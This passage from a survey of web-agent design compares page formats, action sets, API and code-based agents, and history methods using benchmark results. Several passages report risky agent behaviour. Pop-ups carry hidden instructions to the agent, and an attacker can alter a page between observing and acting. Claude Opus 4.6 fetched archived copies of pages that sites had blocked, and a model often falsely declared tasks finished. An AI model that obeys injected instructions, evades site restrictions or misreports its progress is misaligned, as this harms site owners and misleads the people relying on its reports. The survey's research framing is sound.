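| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | WorkArena L1 | 56.7% | 52.7% | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | WebArena | 44.6% | 39.9% | |
| Qwen3-235B | WorkArena L1 | 27.0% | 33.9% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | WebArena | 22.0% | 22.0% | 21.8% |

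On 381 of WebArena's tasks, FocusAgent removed 50% to 63% of the tree. The total cost for GPT-4.1 and Claude, including the cost of having the cheap model read the tree, fell by 16% to 31%.

Only Qwen's gain of 11.2 points on WorkArena is clearly larger than the noise. Claude lost four to five points on both benchmarks, and Kerboua and colleagues attribute most of its failures to the cheap model removing lines it should have kept. For GPT-4.1, the shorter page mainly saved money.

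A much simpler method did as well on WorkArena. It cut the tree into chunks of 400 tokens and kept those that shared the most words with the task and the earlier actions. GPT-4.1 then completed 53.3% of the tasks for $34, compared with 53.2% for $38 when GPT-5-mini selected the lines. But with chunks of 200 tokens the score fell to 45.8%, so the method needs tuning. Cutting off the page after 5,000 tokens lowered GPT-4.1's score by about nine points.

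Shortening the description can also hide an obstacle from the model while leaving it on the page. Kerboua and colleagues tested a version of FocusAgent against pop-ups containing hidden instructions to the agent. With GPT-4.1, the share of successful attacks fell from 90.4% to 1.0%, but the agent completed only 2.0% of its tasks, compared with 51.8% without an attack. FocusAgent had deleted the pop-up's close button from the description along with the instructions, so the pop-up stayed open and blocked everything behind it.

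### Rewriting the page

A scaffold can also have a model rewrite the page and explain it. In one example from *Learning to Contextualize Web Pages for Enhanced Decision Making by LLM Agents*, the agent has to order a silver iPad Pro. The original page outline begins with skip links and an empty shopping cart. The rewritten version lists the quantity box, the colour and storage options and the "Order Now" button, with a sentence on what each is for.

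The method, called LCoW, trains a separate model to rewrite pages. It collects successful runs and generates several rewrites of each page in them. Several language models then try to predict the correct next action from each rewrite. The rewrite that leads the most models to the right action becomes a training example.

| Main model | WorkArena, original page | WorkArena, rewritten page | Change in points |
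|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44.8% | 55.8% | +11.0 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 44.2% | +6.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.1% | 40.0% | +13.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 11.5% | 41.2% | +29.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.2% | 37.0% | +35.8 |

The weakest models gained by far the most. Llama 3.1 8B can hardly use the original page, but with the rewritten one it scores nearly as high as GPT-4o does with the original. The two Llama models were not used to choose the training examples, so the benefit is not limited to the models that were.

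For the stronger models, the gain may come from a weak baseline. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about as well in GenericAgent, without any rewriting, as they did here with LCoW.

Some of the improvement also comes from familiarity with the site. The rewriting model trained on 15 examples of each of the 33 task types in the test, so it could learn what ServiceNow's buttons do. Rewriting without that training was unreliable. When the models rewrote pages for themselves on WebShop, a simulated store, GPT-4o fell from 34.8% to 26.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 26.6% to 12.4%. After three rounds of training, the rewriting model raised GPT-4o to 50.6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 59.8%. Rewriting also takes time, because the agent can't act until a model has written out the new version of the page.

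### Full HTML against the accessibility tree

All these methods assume that the full page is a burden. To test this, Enomoto and colleagues ran the 330 tasks of WorkArena L1 giving the model each page as an accessibility tree, as HTML, and as an accessibility tree with a screenshot. The HTML included styling information showing which elements lie on top of others. The model chose which element to act on by giving its id from the page, and had at most 15 steps per task.

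| Model setting | Tree | HTML | Change in points | Tree and screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high effort | 55.8% | 73.3% | +17.5 | 59.7% |
| GPT-5.1, low effort | 49.1% | 57.9% | +8.8 | 55.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4% | 67.0% | +14.6 | 53.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, large thinking budget | 45.5% | 56.7% | +11.2 | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, small thinking budget | 28.5% | 34.5% | +6.0 | 32.7% |
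| o3-mini, high effort | 39.7% | 32.1% | −7.6 | |
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 46.7% | 38.8% | −7.9 | |
| gpt-oss-120b, low effort | 33.6% | 24.8% | −8.8 | |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 46.4% | 27.6% | −18.8 | |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 20.0% | 18.2% | −1.8 | |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 45.0% | 39.8% | −5.2 | 44.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B Thinking | 33.2% | 26.1% | −7.1 | 33.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B Instruct | 22.7% | 25.5% | +2.8 | 24.8% |
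| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.2% | 3.6% | −14.6 | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0% | 1.2% | +1.2 | |

The difference between two of these scores has a standard error of up to about four points, so the gains for GPT-5.1 at high effort and Claude are real, as are the losses for gpt-oss-20b at high effort and Llama 3.1 70B. Several of the smaller changes could be noise.

The format also changes the measured gap between models. With both models at high effort, GPT-5.1 leads gpt-oss-20b by 9.4 points with the tree and by 45.7 points with HTML. The difference between these leads (the interaction) is 36.3 points, about seven standard errors. The better format for one model is the worse format for another, as the strong version of the matching view predicts. WebChallenger's results showed only that a scaffold helps some models more than others.

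Enomoto and colleagues summarise the pattern as HTML working better for more capable models and the tree for less capable ones, with company-owned models representing the first group and open models the second. But general ability does not explain the results well. With the tree, gpt-oss-20b at high effort scored slightly higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash with its large thinking budget (46.4% to 45.5%), yet HTML lowered gpt-oss-20b's score and raised Gemini's. The difference probably depends on how well a model handles long input. The researchers suggest that this is why o3-mini, which is company-owned but older and smaller, also did worse with HTML.

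They also conclude that more reasoning makes HTML more valuable. For GPT-5.1, going from low to high effort raised the gain with HTML from 8.8 points to 17.5. For Gemini, raising the thinking budget from 128 tokens to 16,384 increased it from 6.0 to 11.2. Both increases are less than two standard errors. The effect was clearly reversed for gpt-oss-20b, where high effort added 26.4 points to the score with the tree but only 9.4 with HTML. More reasoning seems to help with long pages only if the model can already read them reliably.

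### Which tasks gained and which lost

The results differ greatly between types of task, which the overall scores don't show. Enomoto and colleagues report how much each type contributed to the change in the total score. The table below converts those contributions into the number of tasks won or lost by switching from the tree to HTML.

| Type of task | Tasks | GPT-5.1, high effort | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | gpt-oss-20b, high effort |
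|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering lists | 60 | +29 | +39 | +3 |
| Sorting lists | 60 | +22 | 0 | −7 |
| Reading charts | 40 | +10 | +5 | +1 |
| Filling in forms | 50 | −6 | +4 | −18 |
| Ordering from the catalogue | 90 | +2 | 0 | −37 |
| Searching the knowledge base | 10 | +1 | 0 | −4 |
| Using menus | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(The published breakdown for the two Qwen3-VL Thinking models can't be right. It has the larger one losing 33.6 points on catalogue orders, which make up only 27.3 points of the total score.)

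Claude completed 48 more tasks overall with HTML, and 39 of them involved filtering a list. So most of its advantage came from one kind of control on ServiceNow, the only platform in the experiment. The advantage might almost disappear on a site whose filters work well with the tree. Most of gpt-oss-20b's loss came from forms and catalogue orders, which it could often complete from the short page.

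### Invented ids and blocked clicks

To find out why the formats differ, Enomoto and colleagues counted the actions that the browser rejected for five of the model settings. gpt-oss-20b named ids that were not on the page much more often with HTML than with the shorter format. GPT-5.1 made this error hardly more often with HTML, and Gemini made it much more often only when its thinking budget was small. A long page description evidently makes some models more likely to name elements that don't exist.

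Agents also sometimes click on an element that is covered by another one, such as an open menu, which catches the click. This error became rarer with HTML in all five settings, especially for the stronger models. Enomoto and colleagues suggest that strong models read the stacking order from the styling information and avoid the covered elements.

They did not test this directly, which would have meant removing the stacking order from the HTML and rerunning the tasks. It also cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.1 completed ten more chart tasks with HTML. Those tasks mainly require reading values, so the HTML may have contained information that the tree left out. The count also includes only actions that the browser rejects, so it misses worse mistakes, such as successfully clicking the wrong button.

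### Tags, indentation and a weak baseline

The comparison changed the layout of the text as well as its content. The tree used indentation to show which elements are inside others, while the HTML used opening and closing tags. If the models handle tags better than indentation, the tree was at a disadvantage.

Enomoto and colleagues checked this by writing each version in both styles. GPT-5.1 scored 60.0% with the tagged tree, so tags account for 4.2 of the 17.5 points and the extra content for the other 13.3. Gemini with the large thinking budget scored 48.2% with indented HTML, only 2.7 points above the indented tree. HTML still helped, but most of Gemini's 11.2-point gain depended on the tags. The gpt-oss models did worse with HTML in either style, and worst with indented HTML, where gpt-oss-20b fell to 14.8%.

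The tree may also have performed unusually badly in this experiment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 10.9 points lower with the tree here than the older Claude Sonnet 4 had in GenericAgent. GPT-5 in GenericAgent also outscored GPT-5.1 here, even when GPT-5.1 used HTML, though GPT-5 had twice the step limit. Something else in this agent, perhaps its prompt or the way it marked visible and clickable elements, probably lowered its scores. HTML may have made up for that, in which case a well-built agent that uses the tree would gain less than 17.5 points by switching to HTML.

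### How much of the page matters

A month later, in *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents*, Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to shorten HTML without losing what the agent needs. They took pages from successful runs, deleted pieces of information (an element's text, its tag or one of its attributes) and reran the agent to see whether it failed. From these reruns they approximated, for each page, the smallest set of pieces whose removal makes the task fail.

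On WorkArena, where a page has at least 40,000 tokens of HTML, the set contained 1.93 pieces on average, and in 80% of cases it contained only one. The agent needs other parts of the page too, but losing that one piece is enough to make it fail the task.

The researchers call the share of pages on which a shortening method keeps the whole set its "coverage". If H is the full page, R(H) the shortened one and X the critical set,

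coverage = (number of pages with X ⊆ R(H)) / (number of pages)

Methods with higher coverage also had higher success rates, even when they kept the same amount of text. Computing coverage for all 32 configurations took 48 minutes on WorkArena, whereas running the agents took 232 hours.

The study also measured time, which earlier work had mostly ignored. With the full HTML and Qwen3.5-122B as the main model, a step took 65.7 seconds. Prune4Web needed 28 seconds to shorten a page, and FocusAgent needed 106, longer than the step it was supposed to speed up. The comparison disadvantages FocusAgent, which normally reads the much shorter tree with a small model but here read HTML with a model of 397 billion weights.

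The best compromise between speed and accuracy was a filtering program that a language model had improved by trial and error on separate training pages. It ran in a tenth of a second and made each step 2.2 times faster, at 30.2 seconds, but the agent kept only 84% of its original success rate. On WebLinx, a benchmark that scores one action at a time, a similar program made each step 3.1 times faster and kept 89% of the success rate.

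A program tuned for one site may not suit another. Visible text was part of the critical set in 59.5% of cases on WebLinx, compared with 30.5% on WorkArena. Attributes such as `value`, `id` and `class` mattered more on WorkArena. Programmers often choose an `id` or `class` that describes what an element is for, and an accessibility tree usually leaves these out, which may be another reason HTML helps there. None of the five attributes that mattered most on WorkArena directly gives the stacking order.

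### Screenshots, text or both

Adding a screenshot to the tree helped a little in the April experiment. Scores rose in seven of the eight settings that could take images, and the average gain across all eight was 2.7 points. GPT-5.1 at high effort gained 3.9 points with the screenshot, which added about 700 tokens per step, and 17.5 points with HTML, which added 50,000. The researchers did not test HTML together with a screenshot, so the two gains might overlap or add up.

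Other recent comparisons are small or come from outside the web. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 13 of 104 calendar tasks from the tree alone and 9 of 105 with a screenshot added, which is no real difference. *A11y-Compressor* (2026) compared screenshots alone with a text version of the tree across several kinds of computer application. The text did at least as well in every kind, but agents completed no more than a third of the tasks in any kind with either format.

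These results do not show that screenshots are a poor format in general. A model has to learn to turn what it sees into exact positions. After such training, MolmoWeb roughly matched its tree-reading teacher models on WebVoyager. The models in the April experiment named ids, so the results may not carry over to models that click on coordinates.

Screenshots are also available where trees are not. For this reason, *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks across several operating systems, uses only screenshots in its main experiments, and it describes a wider trend toward them. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) found that building a tree also added a lot of time in office programs with many controls, while drawing numbered boxes on a screenshot added almost none.

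A website redesign can cause problems both for agents that work from images and for agents that read text. For *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six versions modelled on different eras of web design. The tasks and content stayed the same, but a search box might move to the bottom of the page or shrink to an icon. Agents that read text initially coped better with these changes than agents that worked from images, but they became brittle after training on a single version. Text is therefore not necessarily the safer choice for a model trained on particular sites.

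### Controls that one format misses

Dense date pickers are hard to operate from a screenshot, and they can also be hard to use from the tree. *A11yLTLNav* (2026) catalogues problems that screen reader users meet, including calendars that open without marking any day as current and calendars that the Tab key skips. An agent that works from the tree and the keyboard would face the same obstacles. The catalogue also includes charts reduced to a single sentence when the task requires comparing several series.

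Unlabelled buttons are a problem for agents that read a page as text. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (2026) examined collections of app screens used to train agents. In the newer collection, about 43% of the elements counted as needing a description had none, and the share was 73% for input controls. The study did not cover web pages, and its count includes some decorative images that need no description. But an agent that gets only the word "button" has to guess what the button does. A screenshot shows the icon, although the model still has to know what the icon means. Software that extracts text from images doesn't help, because the icon contains no text.

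Kwon and Lee warn that their method of dividing a page into regions works less well on canvas applications. *Tactile* (2026), a system that normally uses the tree, switches to images for canvases and for interfaces that require a lot of dragging. The agent then has to aim at coordinates again and may miss.

*A11y-Compressor* describes a consent box on a flight-booking site that stopped the agent whether it used a screenshot or text. With the screenshot, the agent recognised that the box was in the way but kept clicking beside its button until it ran out of steps. With the text, it did not realise that the box blocked the page and tried to use the form behind it. An agent with both could recognise the obstacle in the screenshot and then select the button by its number, which is why Vardanyan recommends combining the formats. Prune4Web similarly plans from the screenshot and chooses elements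 from the HTML.

Sometimes even the screenshot is incomplete. The browser draws the open list of a standard drop-down menu, and the box that asks a user to confirm an action, separately from the page. *ScaleCUA* (2025) found that screenshots taken with browser-automation tools omit both, so an agent working only from these screenshots can open a menu and see no options. Its fix was to have the scaffold expand the menu inside the page and replace the confirmation box with a visible copy.

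## Which actions should the model be allowed?

A short list of simple commands limits what a model can get wrong. If it can only click, type and go back, the worst it can do in one step is click the wrong element or type the wrong text. But tasks then take many steps, and each step requires another call to the model and adds a chance to fail. A command that fills in a whole form or runs a program saves steps, but it can do more damage before the model sees the page again.

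In 2024 AgentOccam raised its success rate on WebArena partly by removing most of the official commands. *Webwright* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead gave the model a terminal where it could write and run any program. GPT-5.4 then scored 26.6 points higher on a test of long web tasks than it had with mouse and keyboard commands.

Agents often leave most of a long list of commands unused. *AgentTell* (2026), a study of how agents leak information through their behaviour, recorded 17 kinds of action across six models. Three kinds (opening an address, clicking and finishing) made up 87.2% of all actions. A rarely used command can still determine whether a task succeeds, as the command for answering a dialog did in the example of the cancelled order.

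### Numbers, coordinates and code

A command also has to identify its target. Scaffolds do this in three ways, which behave differently if the page changes after the model has read it. For example, a "Delete" button might replace a "Cancel" button.

| Method | Example | Likely result after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Number from the page outline | `click [10]` | Clicks "Delete" if the new button has the same number |
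| Coordinates | `click(412, 630)` | Clicks "Delete" if it is in the same place |
| Code | `get_by_role("button", name="Cancel").click()` | Finds no such button and returns an error |

When the model refers to elements by number, the scaffold keeps a table that links each number to an element. In Prune4Web, Zhang and colleagues use this table to store several descriptions of each element, such as its position in the HTML. If an ordinary click fails, their scaffold sends the page a simulated click event. Vardanyan uses version numbers to guard against outdated references because giving every element a code that is unique across all versions uses more tokens.

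Numbers also make it easier to enforce safety rules. The scaffold can look up the label of the chosen element and refuse to click "refund" or "delete" without confirmation. Vardanyan argues that coordinates offer few such guarantees. He tried laying a grid over the screenshot so that the model could write "click 4x7", but gave up because a grid fine enough to target a 24-pixel button covered the page underneath.

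An agent that uses only coordinates depends heavily on the scaffold carrying out and reporting each click correctly. *WebFovea* (2026), which describes such an agent, lists four points at which a step can fail even if the model made the right decision. The scaffold may misread the model's output, the browser may do something other than the intended action, the model may not receive a report of what happened, or the next screenshot may not show the information the model needs.

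Code can identify an element by its role or text. The prompt in *StressWeb* (2026) suggests descriptions like `button:has-text('Submit')` and allows coordinates if these keep failing. Such a description still works after most layout changes, but it may match more than one element. A program for identifying pills on Drugs.com failed at first because several buttons matched its description of "Search", and it worked only with a more specific description.

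Some scaffolds offer more than one way to specify where an action applies. The web agent in *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) can use element references, which the scaffold refreshes with the state of the page, or coordinates measured from the top left corner of the visible area.

An attacker can also change a page to deceive the agent. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) treats the interval between observing and acting as a security flaw. The case for each method of reference rests mostly on examples and experience, since these studies did not compare success rates while changing only that method.

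### Several operations in one call

Vardanyan tested GPT-5.1 on a form with 28 fields. When the model could send several actions in one call, it needed 10 calls instead of 38, took 104.5 seconds instead of 245.1, and used 154,000 tokens instead of 260,000. He tested only one form and gives no success rates, so the test only shows that grouping actions saves time and money.

Grouping may also make an agent more accurate, depending on where its errors come from. If each call has a 99% chance of succeeding regardless of how much it contains, the chance that every call succeeds is 68% with 38 calls and 90% with 10. But if the errors come from misreading individual fields, grouping the fields will not reduce them.

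Grouping actions works best when the page stays the same while they run. On an order form, choosing a country may replace the address fields, and commands the model has written for the old fields will fail. Vardanyan therefore groups only actions that need no check in between.

A scaffold can also offer a common group of actions as a single command. In *LoWAgent* (2026), one action fills in and submits a form. WebChallenger has similar compound actions, and removing them lowered its success rate by 9.7 points.

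Some models group actions without such commands. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 200 long tasks that span several live websites. GPT-5.4 sent an average of 2.03 actions per call, and once sent 24, so it performed roughly 130 actions per task in 64 calls. Claude Opus 4.6 always sent one action per call and used 81 calls per task. Claude completed 44.5% of the tasks and GPT-5.4 completed 33.5%. The models differ in too many ways for this to show that grouping does harm, but grouping did not make up for GPT-5.4's other weaknesses.

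### Tools learned from one website

An agent can also explore a site in advance and write small programs for common tasks there, such as searching the listings or posting a comment. The model can then call these programs, or tools, by name. The tools serve as persistent memory, since the agent saves them and can run them again later.

Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues (2025), in *SkillWeaver*, build such tools in three stages.

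1. A language model looks at the site and proposes a short job that no existing tool covers.
2. The agent practises the job. If another call to a language model judges the attempt successful, the agent's actions become the basis for a Python function with named inputs.
3. The system runs the function on test inputs and corrects it if it fails.

Each site gets 160 rounds of practice and testing. During a real task, the scaffold shows the model only the tools that look relevant and can run from the current page.

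Prabhu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *WALT*, look for functions that a site already provides, such as its search box, filters and sorting. One agent demonstrates a function and another turns the recording into a script. The second agent also looks for a web address that produces the same result. To find the cheapest blue kayak on a site for classified ads, an ordinary agent needs at least eight steps of typing, clicking and scanning. With WALT, the model makes one call:

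`search(query='blue kayak', category='Boats', sort_by='price')`

WALT tests each tool and revises it after a failure. Most tools passed on their first attempt, but a few needed as many as four. If a website later changes and a tool stops working, a fresh agent does the tool's job with ordinary actions.

Both studies compared the same agent with and without its tools. WALT's comparison used the 234 classified-ad tasks in VisualWebArena, a companion to WebArena whose tasks require looking at images.

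| System | Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillWeaver, WebArena | GPT-4o | 22.6% | 29.8% | +7.2 |
| SkillWeaver, WebArena | GPT-4o-mini | 9.2% | 14.1% | +4.9 |
| WALT, classified ads | GPT-4.1 | 34.9% | 36.4% | +1.5 |
| WALT, classified ads | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.6% | 55.3% | +2.7 |
| WALT, classified ads | GPT-5 mini | 57.5% | 61.5% | +4.0 |

SkillWeaver's gains are each about three standard errors. WALT's gains are all less than one standard error, so they are weak evidence of higher accuracy. However, the average number of steps fell for every model with WALT, including from 8.9 to 6.5 for GPT-5 mini.

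Neither paper settles whether stronger or weaker models gain more. Prabhu and colleagues conclude that stronger models do, while Zheng and colleagues stress the large gains of weaker ones. But Zheng and colleagues compare gains as percentages of the starting score. In points, GPT-4o gained more than GPT-4o-mini, which used tools that GPT-4o had made. The difference between the two gains is only 2.3 points, which is less than its standard error.

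A model that has the right tool may still misuse it or overlook it. In one SkillWeaver example, the agent had to find a chocolate chip cookie recipe without nuts. The model chose the right search tool but entered "chocolate chip, -nuts", and the site returned nothing. In another, it did not recognise that an available tool could find a hamburger recipe. Building tools also takes time on every new site, so it makes most sense for sites that people use often.

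### Calling the site directly

Many websites have an application programming interface (API), a set of requests that they accept from other software. An agent that uses the API can skip the pages.

*Beyond Browsing* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared three agents on WebArena. The one that only browsed completed 14.8% of the tasks, the one that only used APIs completed 29.2%, and the one that could do both completed 38.9%. One task was to count a user's contributions to a software project. The browsing agent used up its 15 steps without finding them in a long list, whereas three lines of Python using the API gave the answer.

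The browsing agent was a weak baseline. AgentOccam, which only browsed, reached 43.1% on the same benchmark with GPT-4-Turbo, so a better browsing scaffold might have achieved some of the 24.1-point gain that came from adding APIs. The benefit of APIs also depends on the site. The code-hosting site had 988 documented requests, while the forum had only 31 and no documentation. The forum also had no request for searching its posts, so Song and colleagues had to add some requests themselves.

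Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025), in *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, ran a more controlled comparison. They built four imitation shops that offered the same products through web pages and through two kinds of programming interface, MCP and NLWeb, and gave agents 91 shopping tasks. With MCP, each shop had its own functions. NLWeb added a standard way to ask for products in plain English. The results below are averages for GPT-4.1, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.

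| Interface | Tasks completed | Tokens per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 57% | 241,136 | 291 seconds |
| MCP | 62% | 139,569 | 62 seconds |
| NLWeb | 64% | 71,214 | 53 seconds |

The interfaces made the agents around five times faster but only slightly more successful. Steiner and colleagues also scored, from 0 to 1, how well the agents' product lists matched the correct ones. For clearly specified products, the score rose from 0.77 with web pages to 0.90 with MCP and 0.92 with NLWeb. It improved little or not at all for vague requests and for finding the cheapest product, tasks that depend more on judging which products fit.

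Even this comparison changed more than the permitted actions. The browsing agents used each shop's ordinary search box, while the other agents searched by meaning, which can find a product whose description uses different words from the query. Better search may explain some of the improvement.

For sites without a public interface, *Internal APIs Are All You Need* (2026) proposes that agents discover the requests a site uses internally and share them with each other. SkillWeaver's tools are another substitute. They worked about as well as human-written interfaces on WebArena's shop and forum, but worse on its code-hosting and map sites, which have good interfaces.

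### Webwright and the terminal

Webwright needs no special support from a site. At each step the model writes a terminal command, which can start a browser, run a Playwright script, save a screenshot or search a file. The scaffold returns the output and any errors. The model can open several browsers, close them and start again without losing its scripts and notes, which stay in a folder.

For the customer who wanted to cancel an order, the model might write the following, with an invented order number:

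```python
row = page.get_by_role("row", name="000000170")
row.get_by_role("link", name="View Order").click()
page.once("dialog", lambda d: d.accept())
page.get_by_role("button", name="Cancel").click()
```

The first two lines find the row for that order and open the link inside it. The third prepares to accept the confirmation box, and the fourth clicks "Cancel". In a scaffold with one command per step, this would take at least three calls to the model. But if the model has picked the wrong order, the script will cancel it before the model can detect the mistake.

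The scaffold in Microsoft's *Webwright* has three parts and about 1,000 lines of code, though the figures in its repository add up to somewhat more. This count excludes Playwright, which does much of the difficult work of controlling the browser.

Lu and colleagues found that the model often declared a task finished when it was not. Webwright therefore accepts a task as finished only after the model has run a final script in an empty folder, with logs and screenshots, and judged the result. If the result fails, the agent has to continue.

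| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | 86.7% | 84.7% |
| Online-Mind2Web, hard tasks | 76.6% | 80.5% |
| Average steps on Online-Mind2Web | 26.3 | 21.9 |
| Average cost per task on Online-Mind2Web | $2.37 | $6.09 |
| Odysseys | 60.1% | |

These scores are for a limit of 100 steps. On Online-Mind2Web, the agents reached about 82% after 50 steps, and the remaining 50 added three or four points. The two models' overall scores differ by only six tasks, and Claude leads by about three on the hard tasks, so neither model is clearly better in this scaffold.

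The scripts can also become tools for later tasks. Lu and colleagues gave these tools to Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, and tested it on Online-Mind2Web sites for which they had more than five tools. They report that it could choose the right tools and complete the tasks. But the tools came from solving tasks in the same benchmark, so unless Lu and colleagues withheld the tool made for each test task, the model may sometimes have just rerun a solution that a stronger model had found.

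### GPT-5.4 in other scaffolds

Lu and colleagues compared Webwright with baselines that used the same model, GPT-5.4. On Online-Mind2Web, they ran the model in a conventional agent that clicked on coordinates in screenshots, and Webwright did better on easy, medium and hard tasks. On Odysseys, they compared Webwright's result with the 33.5% that Jang and colleagues had measured for GPT-5.4.

| Scaffold around GPT-5.4 | Online-Mind2Web | Odysseys |
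|---|---|---|
| Webwright | 86.7% | 60.1% |
| Jang and colleagues' computer-use agent | | 33.5% |
| Awadallah and colleagues' single agent | 83.4% | |
| OpenAI's built-in computer use | 93.0% | |

On Online-Mind2Web, Webwright scores only 3.3 points higher than the single agent that generated Fara1.5's training data, a difference of about one standard error. OpenAI reports a higher score than either, although it used a different judge. So a terminal seems to be one good way to run GPT-5.4 on these shorter tasks, and well-built conventional agents do about as well.

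The 26.6-point gain on Odysseys is much larger, at more than five standard errors. By Jang and colleagues' strict measure, an agent completes a task only if it meets every requirement. Their GPT-5.4 agent completed 4 of the 109 hard tasks. The other 91 tasks are easy or medium, so even if Webwright completed all of them, it must also have completed nearly 30 hard ones.

This assumes that Webwright's 60.1% uses the strict measure, as Lu and colleagues' comparison implies. No whole number of tasks out of 200 gives 60.1%, though 119 out of 198 would. If the figure is instead the average share of requirements met, it should be compared with 55.4%, and the gain would be only 4.7 points.

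Assuming the gain is real, writing code may not have caused it. The baseline could already send several actions at once, and it controlled the mouse and keyboard through Python. In eight runs, it put a whole table into a Python command and pasted it into a spreadsheet. But it lacked Playwright's direct access to page elements, Webwright's separate browser sessions, and Webwright's check before finishing.

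That check may matter a great deal on Odysseys, where a task has about six requirements and missing one means failure. Webwright averaged 76.1 steps per task, compared with 64.4 for the baseline, so fewer model calls do not explain its success. It may have done more in each call, or kept going until it had met the remaining requirements. Running the coordinate-clicking agent with the same check would help separate these explanations.

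A coding agent also did better on a newer benchmark. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) has 300 tasks on 20 self-hosted websites, with a limit of 50 steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 30.3% of the tasks in GenericAgent and 48.0% in OpenCode, a programming scaffold connected to a browser through Playwright. The 17.7-point gain is about four and a half standard errors.

The gain was even larger, at 21.3 points, on the 221 tasks with only text and images, so the two agents' different handling of audio and video cannot explain it. Still, OpenCode's browser tools include ordinary commands like click and type, so the model may have gained little from writing code. Kerboua and colleagues warn that such differences generally cannot be attributed to the scaffold's design alone, and that agents taking the same number of steps may use different amounts of computation.

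### Fewer commands in 2024, more in 2026

Lu and colleagues attribute the change to the models' improved ability. They think a tightly designed scaffold helped when models could not reliably write programs or recover from errors, but now limits them. An older comparison using GPT-4o fits this explanation. SkillWeaver's agent without tools, which acted by writing Playwright code, completed 22.6% of WebArena, while GenericAgent, which has a fixed list of commands, completed 31.4%. But SkillWeaver allowed only 10 steps and GenericAgent 30, so the step limit could explain the difference.

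Other evidence from 2024 points the other way. Song and colleagues' agent also wrote Python, and it performed much better once it had documented requests to use. Models of that period could therefore benefit from expressive actions, at least when someone had prepared the right ones.

Yang and colleagues removed commands from AgentOccam for a different reason, to keep to what models know from training, and that reason may explain both cases. Models see a great deal of Python in training. A terminal also keeps the list of commands very short, since the model's only action at each step is to write code. If so, AgentOccam and Webwright both removed unfamiliar commands, and the newer model could do more with the familiar ones that remained.

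The type of task probably matters too. A program can visit 30 pages in a loop and collect the results in a file, which suits the tasks in Odysseys much better than a task that takes five clicks. But moving between sites does not seem to explain the difference. In WebArena-Pro, OpenCode's advantage was 17.1 points on tasks within one site and 18.7 on tasks that crossed several.

The step limit explains little of Webwright's gain on Odysseys, because the baseline was also limited to 100 steps. The tokens and money used per step are harder to compare, because one Webwright step can contain a whole program and Lu and colleagues do not match the two agents on either measure.

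None of these studies ran GPT-5.4 with AgentOccam's short list of commands, or GPT-4-Turbo in Webwright. The comparisons that used GPT-5.4 in both agents mainly compared code with coordinates, which Vardanyan considers a poor way to operate small controls. A scaffold with numbered elements, grouped actions and a check before finishing might close much of the gap without letting the model run arbitrary programs.

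Some developers have good reasons to restrict actions even if that lowers accuracy. *Back to Basics* removed JavaScript, text search and file access from its agents because these bypass the page, and every recorded step had to be an action on something visible in the screenshot. An agent with more available actions can also get around a site's restrictions. When sites blocked Claude Opus 4.6 from a page, it sometimes fetched an archived copy instead, and Jang and colleagues advise developers to build in safeguards against such workarounds.

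## How much of its earlier steps should the agent keep?

A language model retains nothing from one call to the next, so the scaffold's design determines how much information each prompt contains from earlier steps in the same task (history) and from earlier tasks (persistent memory).

In an experiment on short office tasks, showing the model its nine previous pages helped at every model setting. But on research tasks that take dozens of searches, agents found more answers when the scaffold regularly discarded most of the history. Persistent memory can also raise success rates, but the largest gains come from a benchmark whose tasks repeatedly use the same few sites.

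### Ways of keeping a history

The simplest method is full replay, which puts every earlier page and action back into the prompt. A sliding window keeps only the last few steps, so a price from ten pages ago is no longer in the prompt.

A scaffold can also show the current page in full and, for each earlier step, only what changed from the page before. The change may be a single line if the agent ticked a box, or nearly as long as the page itself if the agent followed a link to a new page.

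The model can write its own notes on what matters as it works. In Vardanyan's agent, every command has extra fields for whether the last action worked, what to remember and what to do next. The scaffold keeps the last 40 to 50 steps of this log in detail and condenses or drops the older ones. Notes are essential for work across several tabs, because the agent no longer receives the old page after it switches.

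When an agent summarises, its history grows to a set length and a model then replaces it with a short summary. All these methods choose which steps to keep mainly by age or length, whereas AgentOccam's planning tree chooses by the sub-plan each step belongs to.

### Twenty steps at 10,000 tokens a page

Under full replay, the 200,000 tokens in Vardanyan's 20-step example are only the final prompt. The model has also read all the shorter prompts on the way there, so the total is

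10,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 2,100,000 tokens

The table compares this with the other methods, assuming that a change takes 1,000 tokens, a note 50 and a summary 1,000. It leaves out the instructions and the model's own output.

| What the prompt includes | Tokens in the prompt at step 20 | Tokens read over the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| Every page so far | 200,000 | 2,100,000 |
| The current page and the four before it | 50,000 | 900,000 |
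| A summary after every ten pages | 101,000 | 1,210,000 |
| The current page and earlier changes | 29,000 | 390,000 |
| The current page and notes | 10,950 | 209,500 |

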